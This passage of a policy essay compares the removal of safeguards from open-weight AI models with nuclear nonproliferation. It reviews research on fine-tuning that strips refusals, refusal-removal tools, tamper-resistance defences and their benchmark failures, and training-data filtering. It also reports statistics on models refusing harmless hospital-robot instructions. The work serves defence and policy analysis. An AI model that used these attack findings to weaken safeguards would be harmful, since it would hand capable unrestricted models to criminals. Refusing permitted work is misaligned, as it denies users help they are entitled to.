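Their explanation is that the model still detects a harmful request after fine-tuning but no longer acts on it. Inside the fine-tuned Llama, a signal for refusing still built up as the model processed the request, but a stronger signal for answering overtook it near the end. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97 percent of the preference for refusing. The explanation also fits with how few examples it took to repair the damage. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Nobody knows yet whether the same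 holds for models a hundred times larger.

The subject of the training doesn't seem to matter much. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems weakened safeguards substantially, though less than training on harmful material did.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and calls it accidental tampering when fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards without the developer intending it. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully and convincingly harmful), harmless fine-tuning took one 8-billion-parameter Llama model to an average of 0.35, and deliberate attacks took it to 0.85. Accidents are probably milder in real life than in these tests, because the researchers tried up to 40 training settings for each method and reported the most harmful one that left the model's abilities mostly intact.

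An authority can't rely on that difference to separate accidents from attacks, because the ranges overlap. Someone who wants an unrestricted model could train on a harmless dataset until the refusals are gone and then claim it was an accident, and the training data would be consistent with that claim. India's suppliers had a similar problem in the 1970s, when the question was whether an explosion was "peaceful". But they never had to consider whether India had separated its plutonium by mistake, because running a reactor, even for 40 years, doesn't accidentally produce a stock of separated plutonium.

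### People who want a model that doesn't refuse

Security researchers have the clearest reason to want fewer refusals. To test whether a company's network is safe, they break into it, with permission, using the methods a criminal would use. Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and puts exploit development and authorised break-ins in a group called "high-risk dual use", though it accepts that security professionals do these tasks daily. Whether a task is legitimate depends on who is doing it and under whose authority, and the request alone can't establish either. Anthropic therefore chose to block such tasks for ordinary users of its Claude Fable 5 model until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

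Even the prohibited group includes some work that defenders do. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise evading detection, but blocks it because of the harm it can do.

Anthropic offers professionals a separate product, Claude Mythos 5, which Baptista and Chen reported is a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. OpenAI offers vetted users GPT-5.6-Cyber on similar terms. This is roughly what France and Britain did for Japan and Germany when they reprocessed those countries' fuel at La Hague and Sellafield, which gave the customers the benefit of reprocessing without building a plant. The AI arrangement gives the provider more control, since France sent plutonium back as fuel, while Anthropic never sends anyone the weights.

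A ban on safeguard removal would burden some honest users, because vetted access doesn't work for everybody with a good reason. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software may not pass vetting, and a foreign government may not want an American company reading its security tests. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that advanced defensive tools should also reach open-source developers and smaller security teams. Z.ai has an obvious interest in saying so, but at least one good example supports it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the largest website for sharing models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems. Z.ai also planned to keep GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, though it is hard to see how that could bind anyone who has downloaded the weights.

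Unrestricted models may also have legitimate uses in fighting crime. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, on using them to catch criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, says police could use them to simulate possible attacks.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular free tool for removing refusals, told NPR that an AI model is a tool for processing and finding information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask, which he says creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also worries that if only the powerful can use unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

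Some evidence supports the complaint that models are overcautious. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models harmless instructions for a simulated hospital robot. On average the models refused about 12 percent of them, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly half. Those models now have successors, and a hospital robot is an unusual setting, but someone whose ordinary request is refused still has a fair grievance.

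Weidmann is also right that vetted access lets a few companies decide who counts as a defender, but his conclusion is harder to accept. A security firm that needs an unrestricted model needs only one copy on its own machines, and its work doesn't require making that copy public. The people who download a public copy include the firm's adversaries. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that cybercriminals increasingly build malicious services on models without refusals. Alice's researchers found a member of a cybercrime forum recommending Weidmann's tool to someone who wanted help with scam calls. Hunter has a different worry, which applies even if the information is easy to find. Some altered models respond to a plan for a bombing with cheerful encouragement, which could matter a great deal to someone who has nobody else to talk to.

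The case for unrestricted models is much weaker in biology than in computer security. Many people defend computer networks, and they need to do most of what attackers do. Very few people need a model's help to make a pathogen more dangerous, and those who do this research already work in institutions that could apply for access. A rule that allowed private removal of safeguards for security work but not for biology would fit these needs fairly well, but the usual methods don't remove refusals one subject at a time.

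### A hospital's fine-tuned model

Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model because patient records can't leave the building. It fine-tunes the model on several thousand of its own letters and notes, checks that its summaries are accurate, and gives it to the staff. Nobody checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and the fine-tuning has removed most of its refusals.

The hospital can't tell from the published evidence on medical models whether to expect this. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, tested models in Japanese conversations that gradually pushed them towards breaking medical ethics, and scored the answers from 1 to 10 for safety. Two medical models built on Alibaba's Qwen3 scored lower than the originals, with 4.50 against 5.60 and 4.85 against 6.40. Nakao and Takemoto found no overall effect when they compared 14 medical models with the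 general models behind them, using instructions such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. Half of the medical versions behaved better. This is only limited reassurance, because most of the medical models came from Meta's Llama family, whose general models already followed about 80 percent of the harmful instructions and so had few refusals to lose.

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) gives a reason the averages may mislead. Across three pairs of models, medical training changed the form of the risk but not its overall level. Models trained further on biomedical text gave less information about the doses patients should take, and their answers sounded more confident.

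A law against fine-tuning would stop the hospital from doing something useful. A law against deliberately removing safeguards would not affect the hospital, but it would also miss anyone who used a similar purpose as cover. A law against weakening safeguards, whatever the motive, would apply to the hospital even though it didn't know it had done so. The hospital could comply with little effort by testing the model's refusals before and after training and, if the small-model results carry over, adding a few dozen safety examples.

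A hospital that fine-tunes a model may have good reason to remove some of the model's refusals. A poisons unit has to ask which doses kill, and a doctor examining an abused child has to describe injuries that a cautious model won't discuss. The hospital's engineers might properly train the model to help with such work, but the same training run could accidentally remove its refusals about nerve agents.

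Whether the hospital shares the model matters most to people outside it. While the model stays behind staff logins, the main danger is to patients, and hospitals already have regulators for that. If the hospital uploads the model for other hospitals to use, strangers can also download a capable model that doesn't refuse. An authority can establish whether someone published a model, and whether they tested it first, without determining their intent. A duty to test before publishing would therefore be fairer to the hospital than a rule about intent, and harder to evade with a cover story. However, it wouldn't apply to a criminal group that alters a model and keeps it to itself.

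## Making the product resist the step

A developer might be able to stop people from altering a model in private by releasing one that is hard to alter. Nuclear engineers tried something similar in the 1970s, looking for fuel whose plutonium would be too difficult to extract, or useless once extracted. They found some protection against thieves but little against governments. Most attempts to harden AI models have done worse. The partial exception is leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can reveal less of it.

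### Protection that fades

Spent fuel's radiation helps protect it from thieves, so IAEA guidance lets operators guard certain fuel less strictly while it gives off more than 100 rem an hour at one metre. But at 100 rem an hour, someone standing a metre away would take five hours to receive a fatal dose, and a thief might need much less time or be willing to die.

The barrier also weakens as the caesium-137 decays. An assembly that gives off 10,000 rem an hour at its surface ten years after leaving the reactor will give off about 1,250 after a century and about 12 after three centuries, but nearly all its plutonium-239 will remain. Some physicists therefore call a burial site of very old fuel a plutonium mine.

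Radiation was never much of an obstacle to a government with a shielded plant, as India showed.

### Spoiling plutonium for weapons

A more ambitious idea was to make the plutonium useless for bombs even after someone had separated it. A similar approach works well for uranium. A government can dilute bomb-grade uranium with uranium-238 until nobody can make a weapon from it, then sell it as reactor fuel. Anyone who wants to recover the weapons material needs an enrichment plant.

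Plutonium has no harmless isotope that could do the same job. Plutonium-240 makes a bomb less reliable without preventing an explosion. In the late 1970s some engineers suggested plutonium-238, because a kilogram of it gives off more than 500 watts of heat, which might ruin the other parts of a bomb. Reactor operators could produce more of it by adding neptunium to fresh fuel. But a weapons designer can work on ways to cool the bomb, and every honest user would have to handle hotter fuel. The IAEA exempts plutonium from its safeguards because of this heat only if more than 80 percent of it is plutonium-238, and the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel contains a few percent at most. The US National Academy of Sciences' *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium* concludes that no such dilution is practical for plutonium.

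In 1978, Walter Marshall of the UK Atomic Energy Authority and Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, proposed another reprocessing plant, Civex, that would never produce pure plutonium. It would always leave enough fission products in the material to keep it dangerous to handle. This might stop a thief, but a government that owned the plant could change the process or finish the separation somewhere else.

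### The search for a technical fix

In October 1977, six months after President Carter deferred American reprocessing, the United States called a conference in Washington to study all such ideas together. The result was the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. Skjoldebrand reports in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* that 40 countries attended the first conference and 66 had taken part by the last one in February 1980. Eight working groups held 134 meetings, and the IAEA reproduced some 25,000 pages of their reports.

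The evaluation did not find a fuel cycle that was safe by design. It concluded that technical changes could do a lot to prevent theft, but much less to stop a government that already owned the plant. The closing statement listed "technical, legal and institutional measures" together and recommended no single remedy.

The evaluation was more useful on whether anyone needed to reprocess. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff memo, it found that operators could store spent fuel safely for a long time, that burying it without reprocessing looked realistic, and that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money at best. These findings supported the American position but were not binding, because the participants had agreed from the start that the evaluation was a study and not a negotiation.

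The United States had strong reasons to want a technical fix and would surely have promoted one if the experts had found it. In 1999 its Department of Energy was still setting up a task force to look for technical ways to make civilian nuclear power harder to misuse. This makes it less likely that the participants simply reached the conclusion that suited them, although Japan and the United Kingdom, which chaired the group on reprocessing, both had reprocessing programmes.

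### The spent fuel standard

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had tonnes of weapons plutonium they no longer needed. They couldn't make it unusable in weapons, so they had to decide how difficult it should be to recover. The National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994) proposed a "spent fuel standard", under which surplus plutonium should not be significantly easier to recover and use in weapons than the plutonium in commercial spent fuel.

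Stopping there was sensible. The world's spent fuel held about 1,400 tonnes of plutonium by 2000, and the two governments agreed that year to dispose of 34 tonnes each. Making their surplus much harder to recover than the plutonium in spent fuel would have cost a lot of money and protected only about 5 percent of the total, and a determined country could have turned to the rest.

The National Academy of Sciences saw two ways to meet the standard. The plutonium could be made into mixed-oxide fuel and run through a reactor once, or it could be sealed in glass or ceramic with highly radioactive waste, inside steel containers about as heavy, bulky and radioactive as spent fuel. In difficult cases, the academy recommended judging the whole object and not just the plutonium compound inside it, because plutonium in a container that is easy to cut open is less protected than its chemistry alone would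 suggest.

The US Department of Energy adopted the standard and the two governments later agreed on it, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Confronting the Paradox in Plutonium Policies*. But the United States dropped the glass and ceramic route in 2002, and in 2018 it abandoned its unfinished mixed-oxide plant because of the cost. It turned instead to diluting and burying the plutonium without a radiation barrier. Russia had suspended the agreement in 2016, complaining among other things that someone could recover diluted plutonium.

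OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss when it gave weight to whether the model was more dangerous than models people could already download. The comparison is much less stable for AI. Extracting plutonium from spent fuel is about as hard now as it was in 1994, whereas the best downloadable model changes every few months. Each release that meets the standard can also loosen it for the next.

### How to measure a model's resistance

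A model is tamper-resistant to the degree that it stays safe when someone changes its weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made this idea more exact by treating it as a contest. The developer releases a model. An attacker with a limited amount of computing then changes the weights in any way they like. The safeguard is resistant if the model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attacks. One way to write this is

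D(B) = max H(m(θ)), over all modifications m that cost no more than B

where θ stands for the released weights, m(θ) for the weights after a modification, H for a score of how harmful the resulting model is, and B for the attacker's budget. D(B) is the harm that remains after the best attack the attacker can afford. A lower figure means a more resistant model.

The definition has to require the released model to be useful, because otherwise a developer could get an excellent score by replacing the weights with random noise. The altered model has to be useful too, because one that agrees to everything but has forgotten most of what it knew isn't much of a threat. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B scored 18 percent on that test,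 down from 59 before the attack.

The result depends largely on the attacker's budget. A bigger budget adds options and removes none, so D(B) never falls as B grows. An attacker who could train a comparable model from scratch could leave out the safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that the attacker has a much smaller budget than the original training required, which still leaves an enormous range. Their example of a reasonable limit is 500 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights based on a small batch of examples.

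TamperBench shows how much a defence's measured strength depends on the attack budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and very little harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, tuning cut the harm score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then attacked the same defended models at full strength, and every one scored at least 0.82. A developer could truthfully advertise the 0.07, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from it without knowing the budget.

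Nobody can calculate D(B) exactly, because doing so would require trying every possible modification. Testers try a few dozen and report the worst result, so the true figure may be higher. Engineers assessing a container of plutonium have an easier task, because the chemistry of extracting the plutonium has been well understood for decades.

### Rehearsing the attack

One way to harden a model is to practise against simulated attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. In each round, a program fine-tunes the current model as an attacker would and measures how well the attack worked. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. The developer is looking for weights θ that minimise

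λ₁ × (average success of the simulated attacks on θ) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each part.

The results depended heavily on the measure of success used in training. When the researchers trained the model only to make the attacker's predictions wrong, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then quickly recovered. Training the model so that its answers would stay close to random after an attack worked better. The finished models resisted hundreds of steps in tests with up to 26 attacks.

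The definition of resistance depends on the best attack, but TAR trains against the average of a sample of attacks. An attacker needs to find only one method that the sample didn't prepare the model for.

TAR also simulates a fresh attack for every adjustment, which makes long attacks too expensive to rehearse. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a cheaper method, PATCHER. It runs one simulated attack for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, called δ. It then spends 1,000 steps training the model to answer safely both as it is (θ) and with the change added (θ + δ), before simulating a new attack. PATCHER repeats this 15 times. It is an approximate way of solving

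min over θ of [ max over δ of loss(θ + δ) ]

in which the attacker picks the change that does the most damage and the developer picks the weights that suffer least from it.

The same paper derives a limit on how far this kind of practice can mislead the developer. For small step sizes, the relative error in the direction of each adjustment is at most roughly

η × [a × T_test + b × (T_test − T_train)]

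where η is the step size, T_test is the number of steps in the real attack, T_train is the number in the rehearsal, and a and b depend on the model. Longer rehearsals shrink the second term, which is the argument for PATCHER. The first term remains even when the rehearsal is as long as the attack, so the guarantee gets weaker as the attacker takes more steps. Reusing δ adds only a much smaller error, up to a point.

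The main experiments used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and attacks of 2,000 steps. The table shows the share of harmful requests from one standard set that the model fully answered after an attack. The attacks used three collections of harmful examples, and only the first resembled the data in PATCHER's rehearsals.

| Attacker's examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
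| Similar to the rehearsals | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Second collection | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Third collection | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER did very well against the attack used in its training. Against the third collection it barely helped on this set of requests, and helped somewhat more on two others. Its protection weakened as the attacker used more examples. Simulating 300 attack steps in training instead of 50 made a large difference, but going beyond 300 added little. The training took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training, which is manageable for a large developer. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, but a rival team ran it here and may not have got the best results it can give.

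Building a model to resist fine-tuning is the nearest AI equivalent of the radiation that protects spent fuel. In both cases, the dangerous material stays where it is but is harder to get at. But radiation threatens everyone who handles the fuel, every time, whereas a model's defence protects nobody once one person has defeated it and shared the result. Radiation also fades at a predictable rate, while a model's protection can fail suddenly if someone thinks of a better attack, even though the weights don't decay.

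### How defences did in TamperBench

Published defences of this kind have generally failed when other researchers tested them, even with simple attacks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In independent tests, the best defences resisted only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

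TamperBench is an attempt to settle such disagreements by giving every defence the same test. Its main comparison covers 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of them are versions of one Llama 3 model to which other researchers had already added defences. Hossain and colleagues ran nine types of attack. Two used harmless fine-tuning, six used deliberately harmful fine-tuning, and one disturbed the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights.

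Every model's harm score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The six harmful kinds of fine-tuning were about equally effective, with averages between 0.76 and 0.84, so an attacker blocked from using one would probably switch to another. Larger size didn't protect models either. In a smaller trial, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

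Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences, each to three models of about 8 billion parameters. The standard Llama 3 chat model, with no special defence, averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks.

| Defence | Result after malicious attacks |
|---|---|
| TAR | 0.79 on the Llama 3 chat model, no benefit on the other two |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two chat models |
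| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or more on Llama, with general knowledge scores down from 38–46% to 7–9% |

The lower scores for CTRL and T-Vaccine shouldn't count in their favor, because the models with these defenses got only 7 to 9 percent right on the knowledge test. Each question offers up to ten answers, so that is no better than guessing. The version of TAR that its developers released has a milder form of the same problem. It lowered the score for the worst attack by 0.12, but the model got only 18 percent on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answering in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

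These results apply to small models and to defences that try to preserve refusals. Hossain and colleagues did not test models that never had the dangerous knowledge.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a model in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of some of them.

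The filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of technical terms, and over 90 percent pass. A small AI classifier can then read the rest and decide which to drop. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8 percent of those in the main training run. Many of the removed documents must have been harmless.

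To see what the models knew, the researchers used the biology part of WMDP, the test behind the safety gap measurements. They found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right, which makes the 55 percent scored by the smallest Llama model in those measurements much less impressive. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

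The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to threats. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best defences added after training withstood. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened the other defences. A hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model on its own letters would therefore be unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

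The attack was small in absolute terms. It used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training and took two graphics processors 17 hours, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 an hour each. Someone who can run 10,000 steps can easily run more. O'Brien and colleagues concede this but argue that good data would be harder to get. The WMDP documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and real weapons information would take rarer expertise. Their argument seems right for the first attacker, but not for anyone who downloads the modified model.

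Larger models might behave differently, and the evidence so far is mixed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents instead gave a fraction of about 1/30. By this measure, filtering became more effective as models grew, but larger models also needed less retraining, as a share of their original training, to learn what had been filtered out.

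The side effects were fairly small. Rathi and Radford's models lost a little knowledge of general biology, the subject closest to medicine, and no measurable knowledge of other sciences. They could also still learn to refuse medical questions, although one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates the choice of training data and audits that give testers full access as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The comparison with the alternatives supports its rating of training data, though the endorsement isn't independent because the institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*.

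AI developers can use this method to try to keep dangerous capabilities from forming, but reactor designers have no equivalent. Any fuel that is mostly uranium-238 makes plutonium. Thorium fuel largely avoids that but makes uranium-233, which also works in bombs. The usual way to make uranium-233 unusable in bombs is to mix in uranium-238, which makes plutonium again.

The closest AI counterpart to spoiling plutonium is teaching a model false facts, so that an attacker gets unreliable information. O'Brien and colleagues also tried this. They had another AI model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess well. Even if the method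 worked, it would be easier to undo than a mixture of isotopes, because an attacker can correct the false facts.

### What a filter can't keep out

A filtered model can still use information given to it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and gave each model the relevant summary along with the question. The filtered models did well because the summaries contained the answers. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up, prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the models. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied summaries together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, still lists outside tools such as online search as a limit on what filtering can guarantee.

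O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, the attacker could look it up without a model's help. This is partly convincing. A human expert gets far more out of a library than a beginner does, because the expert knows what to look for and which sources to distrust. Casper and colleagues expect the same of models, so a model without the relevant information would be less dangerous, even with a search engine, than a model trained on it. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

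The nuclear comparison fails here because an attacker can supply a model's missing facts in a text file, whereas the owner of reactor fuel that contained no plutonium would have to irradiate more uranium or find a supplier. For hosted models this could be an advantage, because a provider could train a model without certain facts and let only trusted researchers connect it to a restricted library that contains them.

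Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of danger than others. It removed precise scientific facts that appear in a small share of documents. But when other researchers filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, the models sometimes became easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, can't be filtered out because it doesn't depend on particular documents. Even for technical knowledge, the results depend on how the filtering is done. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why. A developer may also not discover that a filter is bad until the end of the most expensive training run, and would then have to start again.

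Hacking is probably the hardest case. Defenders need much of what attackers know, so the same documents are useful to both. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate the two uses, and ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that would pass every filter. Filtering documents may also not be enough, because part of the skill of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came from practising on cyber tasks. A developer can leave out that practice too, but a model that is good at reading, writing and debugging software already has much of what it needs for hacking, and other people could supply the practice after its release.

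## Conditions that suppliers attach

A developer that can't make a model resist alteration can still attach conditions when it supplies one. Nuclear suppliers have done this for half a century, and their conditions still matter long after delivery because a reactor needs new fuel every year or two. A downloaded model keeps working without anything more from its developer. Developers get similar leverage only by keeping the weights on their own machines, which customers have good reasons to dislike.

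### New rules after India's test

India's 1974 nuclear explosion showed that suppliers could not rely on a buyer's promise of peaceful use. The following year seven supplier countries, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common terms of sale. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published guidelines in 1978. The guidelines required buyers to rule out nuclear explosions of any kind, so a buyer could no longer argue that peaceful ones were allowed. Suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling reprocessing and enrichment plants.

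When the suppliers began meeting, France was arranging to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea cancelled its order in 1976 under American pressure, and France pulled out of the Pakistani deal in 1978, which delayed Pakistan's work on a plutonium bomb. Pakistan made its first bombs from enriched uranium instead, with the help of centrifuge designs stolen from the Netherlands.

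The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 set stricter conditions for American exports. A country that wants American reactors or fuel must sign a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The Arms Control Association (2026) lists nine conditions for these agreements. What the United States supplies must stay under IAEA safeguards permanently, and a partner without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The partner needs American consent to reprocess fuel that came from the United States or that it used in an American reactor. If the partner sets off a nuclear device or violates its IAEA safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied.

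These rights can extend to other countries' sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* notes that foreign companies might need American consent to export equipment containing American technology. The South Korean company KEPCO, which is bidding to build Saudi Arabia's first reactors, might need this consent because its designs are based on American ones.

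The terms are stricter for some partners than for others. The table is based on the Arms Control Association's account, Just Security, and Menton (2026), *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*.

| Partner | Terms on enrichment and reprocessing |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, Taiwan | Binding ban on both |
| Vietnam | Political commitment to buy fuel on the international market |
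| Japan | Advance consent to reprocess civilian fuel |
| South Korea | Enrichment below 20 percent if a joint commission agrees (terms under renegotiation) |
| Saudi Arabia | Enrichment possible after a two-year joint study, if both governments agree in writing |

The United Arab Emirates accepted a ban on reprocessing in 2009, and American officials began calling such terms the "gold standard". Menton counts only two agreements out of 26 that meet it. The United States holds a right of consent over Japanese reprocessing, but it gave its approval in advance, at a time when American companies had given up reprocessing at home. Japan can plan to open its Rokkasho plant partly because of that approval, so how much a consent right restricts reprocessing depends on the government that holds it.

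### South Korea and Saudi Arabia in late 2026

The United States had long opposed letting South Korea enrich uranium, but President Trump reversed that policy in November 2025. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that formal talks on this and other summit agreements opened in Seoul in June 2026. By July the talks on enrichment and reprocessing were moving much more slowly than expected, according to *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건* (유, 2026). *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the two governments were still discussing changes to their 123 agreement in September.

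At the same summit, South Korea pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States. In November, Ji (2026) reported in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* that delays in that investment were holding back nuclear cooperation. A right that Congress created to prevent proliferation is now linked to a trade negotiation.

Saudi Arabia signed its agreement with the United States in July 2026, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress in August. Saudi Arabia did not have to give up enrichment or reprocessing, or accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. Instead, the IAEA will carry out extra inspections at places where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association objects that this won't help inspectors find a secret plant elsewhere.

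Under the U.S.-Saudi deal, any enrichment would initially be limited to 5 percent uranium-235, and raising the limit to 20 percent would require a further study. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the first study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free after ten years to pursue it alone or with another country. The United States would then have no say over material produced without its help.

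The day after the United States and Saudi Arabia announced their nuclear deal, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries have recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition. In early December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) projected that the 30-year agreement would take effect later that month, but said the new Congress might make it difficult to carry out.

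When a supplier makes a concession to one partner, others soon use it to argue for their own. The United Arab Emirates can ask to revise its agreement if a neighbour gets better terms. Four days after the Saudi signing was announced, The Korea Times' editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) used the Saudi terms to demand more for South Korea.

### Why a reactor's owner keeps needing its supplier

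Operators usually replace between a quarter and a third of a reactor's fuel every 12 to 24 months. If the supplier stops deliveries, the reactor can run until it has used up the fuel already in it and any reserve. The operator also needs spare parts, safety advice and people who know the design. Another company can sometimes make compatible fuel, but that company has to match the original assemblies closely and convince a regulator that its own are safe. Ukraine began testing American fuel in its Soviet-designed reactors in 2005 and still partly depended on Russian fuel when Russia invaded in 2022.

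A government deciding whether to break its promises has to weigh the likely punishment against what it would gain. In simplified form, the supplier's conditions deter it if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that suppliers notice and respond, L is the loss from being cut off, and G is the gain from breaking the promise. A country that gets a quarter of its electricity from imported reactors has a large L. India's L was small in 1974, because it could fuel CIRUS with its own uranium, and it kept the reactor running without Canada until 2010.

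Russia supplies the fuel for Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station, and takes it back after use under an agreement signed in 2005, so Iran has no need for an enrichment plant or a reprocessing plant. Russia held back the first load of fuel, which the reactor needed to start, for most of 2007. Officially, this was because Iran was late with its payments, but many observers thought Russia was using the delivery to press Iran over its enrichment work.

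Taking fuel back protects against reprocessing better than a consent right does, because it eventually removes the plutonium from the country. But spent fuel has to cool for several years before shipment. If Russia collected each batch after five years, a reactor the size of Bushehr would always have roughly a tonne of plutonium in its pool, enough for more than 100 explosives. The arrangement also did not cover Iran's separate enrichment plants, which kept operating throughout.

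A country keeps its spent fuel when a supplier cuts off fresh fuel. After ten years, a 1-gigawatt reactor has produced about 2.3 tonnes of plutonium, and a government willing to lose the electricity could still try to reprocess the spent fuel. The supplier's legal right to demand the fuel back helps only if that government hands it over. The threat of losing electricity is often enough to deter reprocessing, but it can't physically prevent it.

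### What an AI supplier can see, refuse or withdraw

A person who has downloaded an open-weight model loses nothing if the developer cuts off contact, so L in the inequality is close to zero. The developer probably won't find out what the person does, so p is close to zero too. Developers have four main ways to attach conditions, and only the last two in the table give them lasting control.

| Condition | What the supplier can see | What it can refuse | What it can withdraw |
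|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for downloaded weights | What users choose to publish | Legal permission for certain uses | Legal permission, but not the copy |
| Delayed release | All use before the weights come out | Publication, until it happens | Nothing after publication |
| Hosted access | Requests, answers and account details | Any request or customer | The whole model, immediately |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training examples and the altered model's behaviour | Suspicious data, or a model that fails its tests | The altered model |

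Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This standard software licence lets people do almost anything with the models as long as they keep the copyright notice. Meta's stricter licence for its Llama models bans military use, among other things, and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

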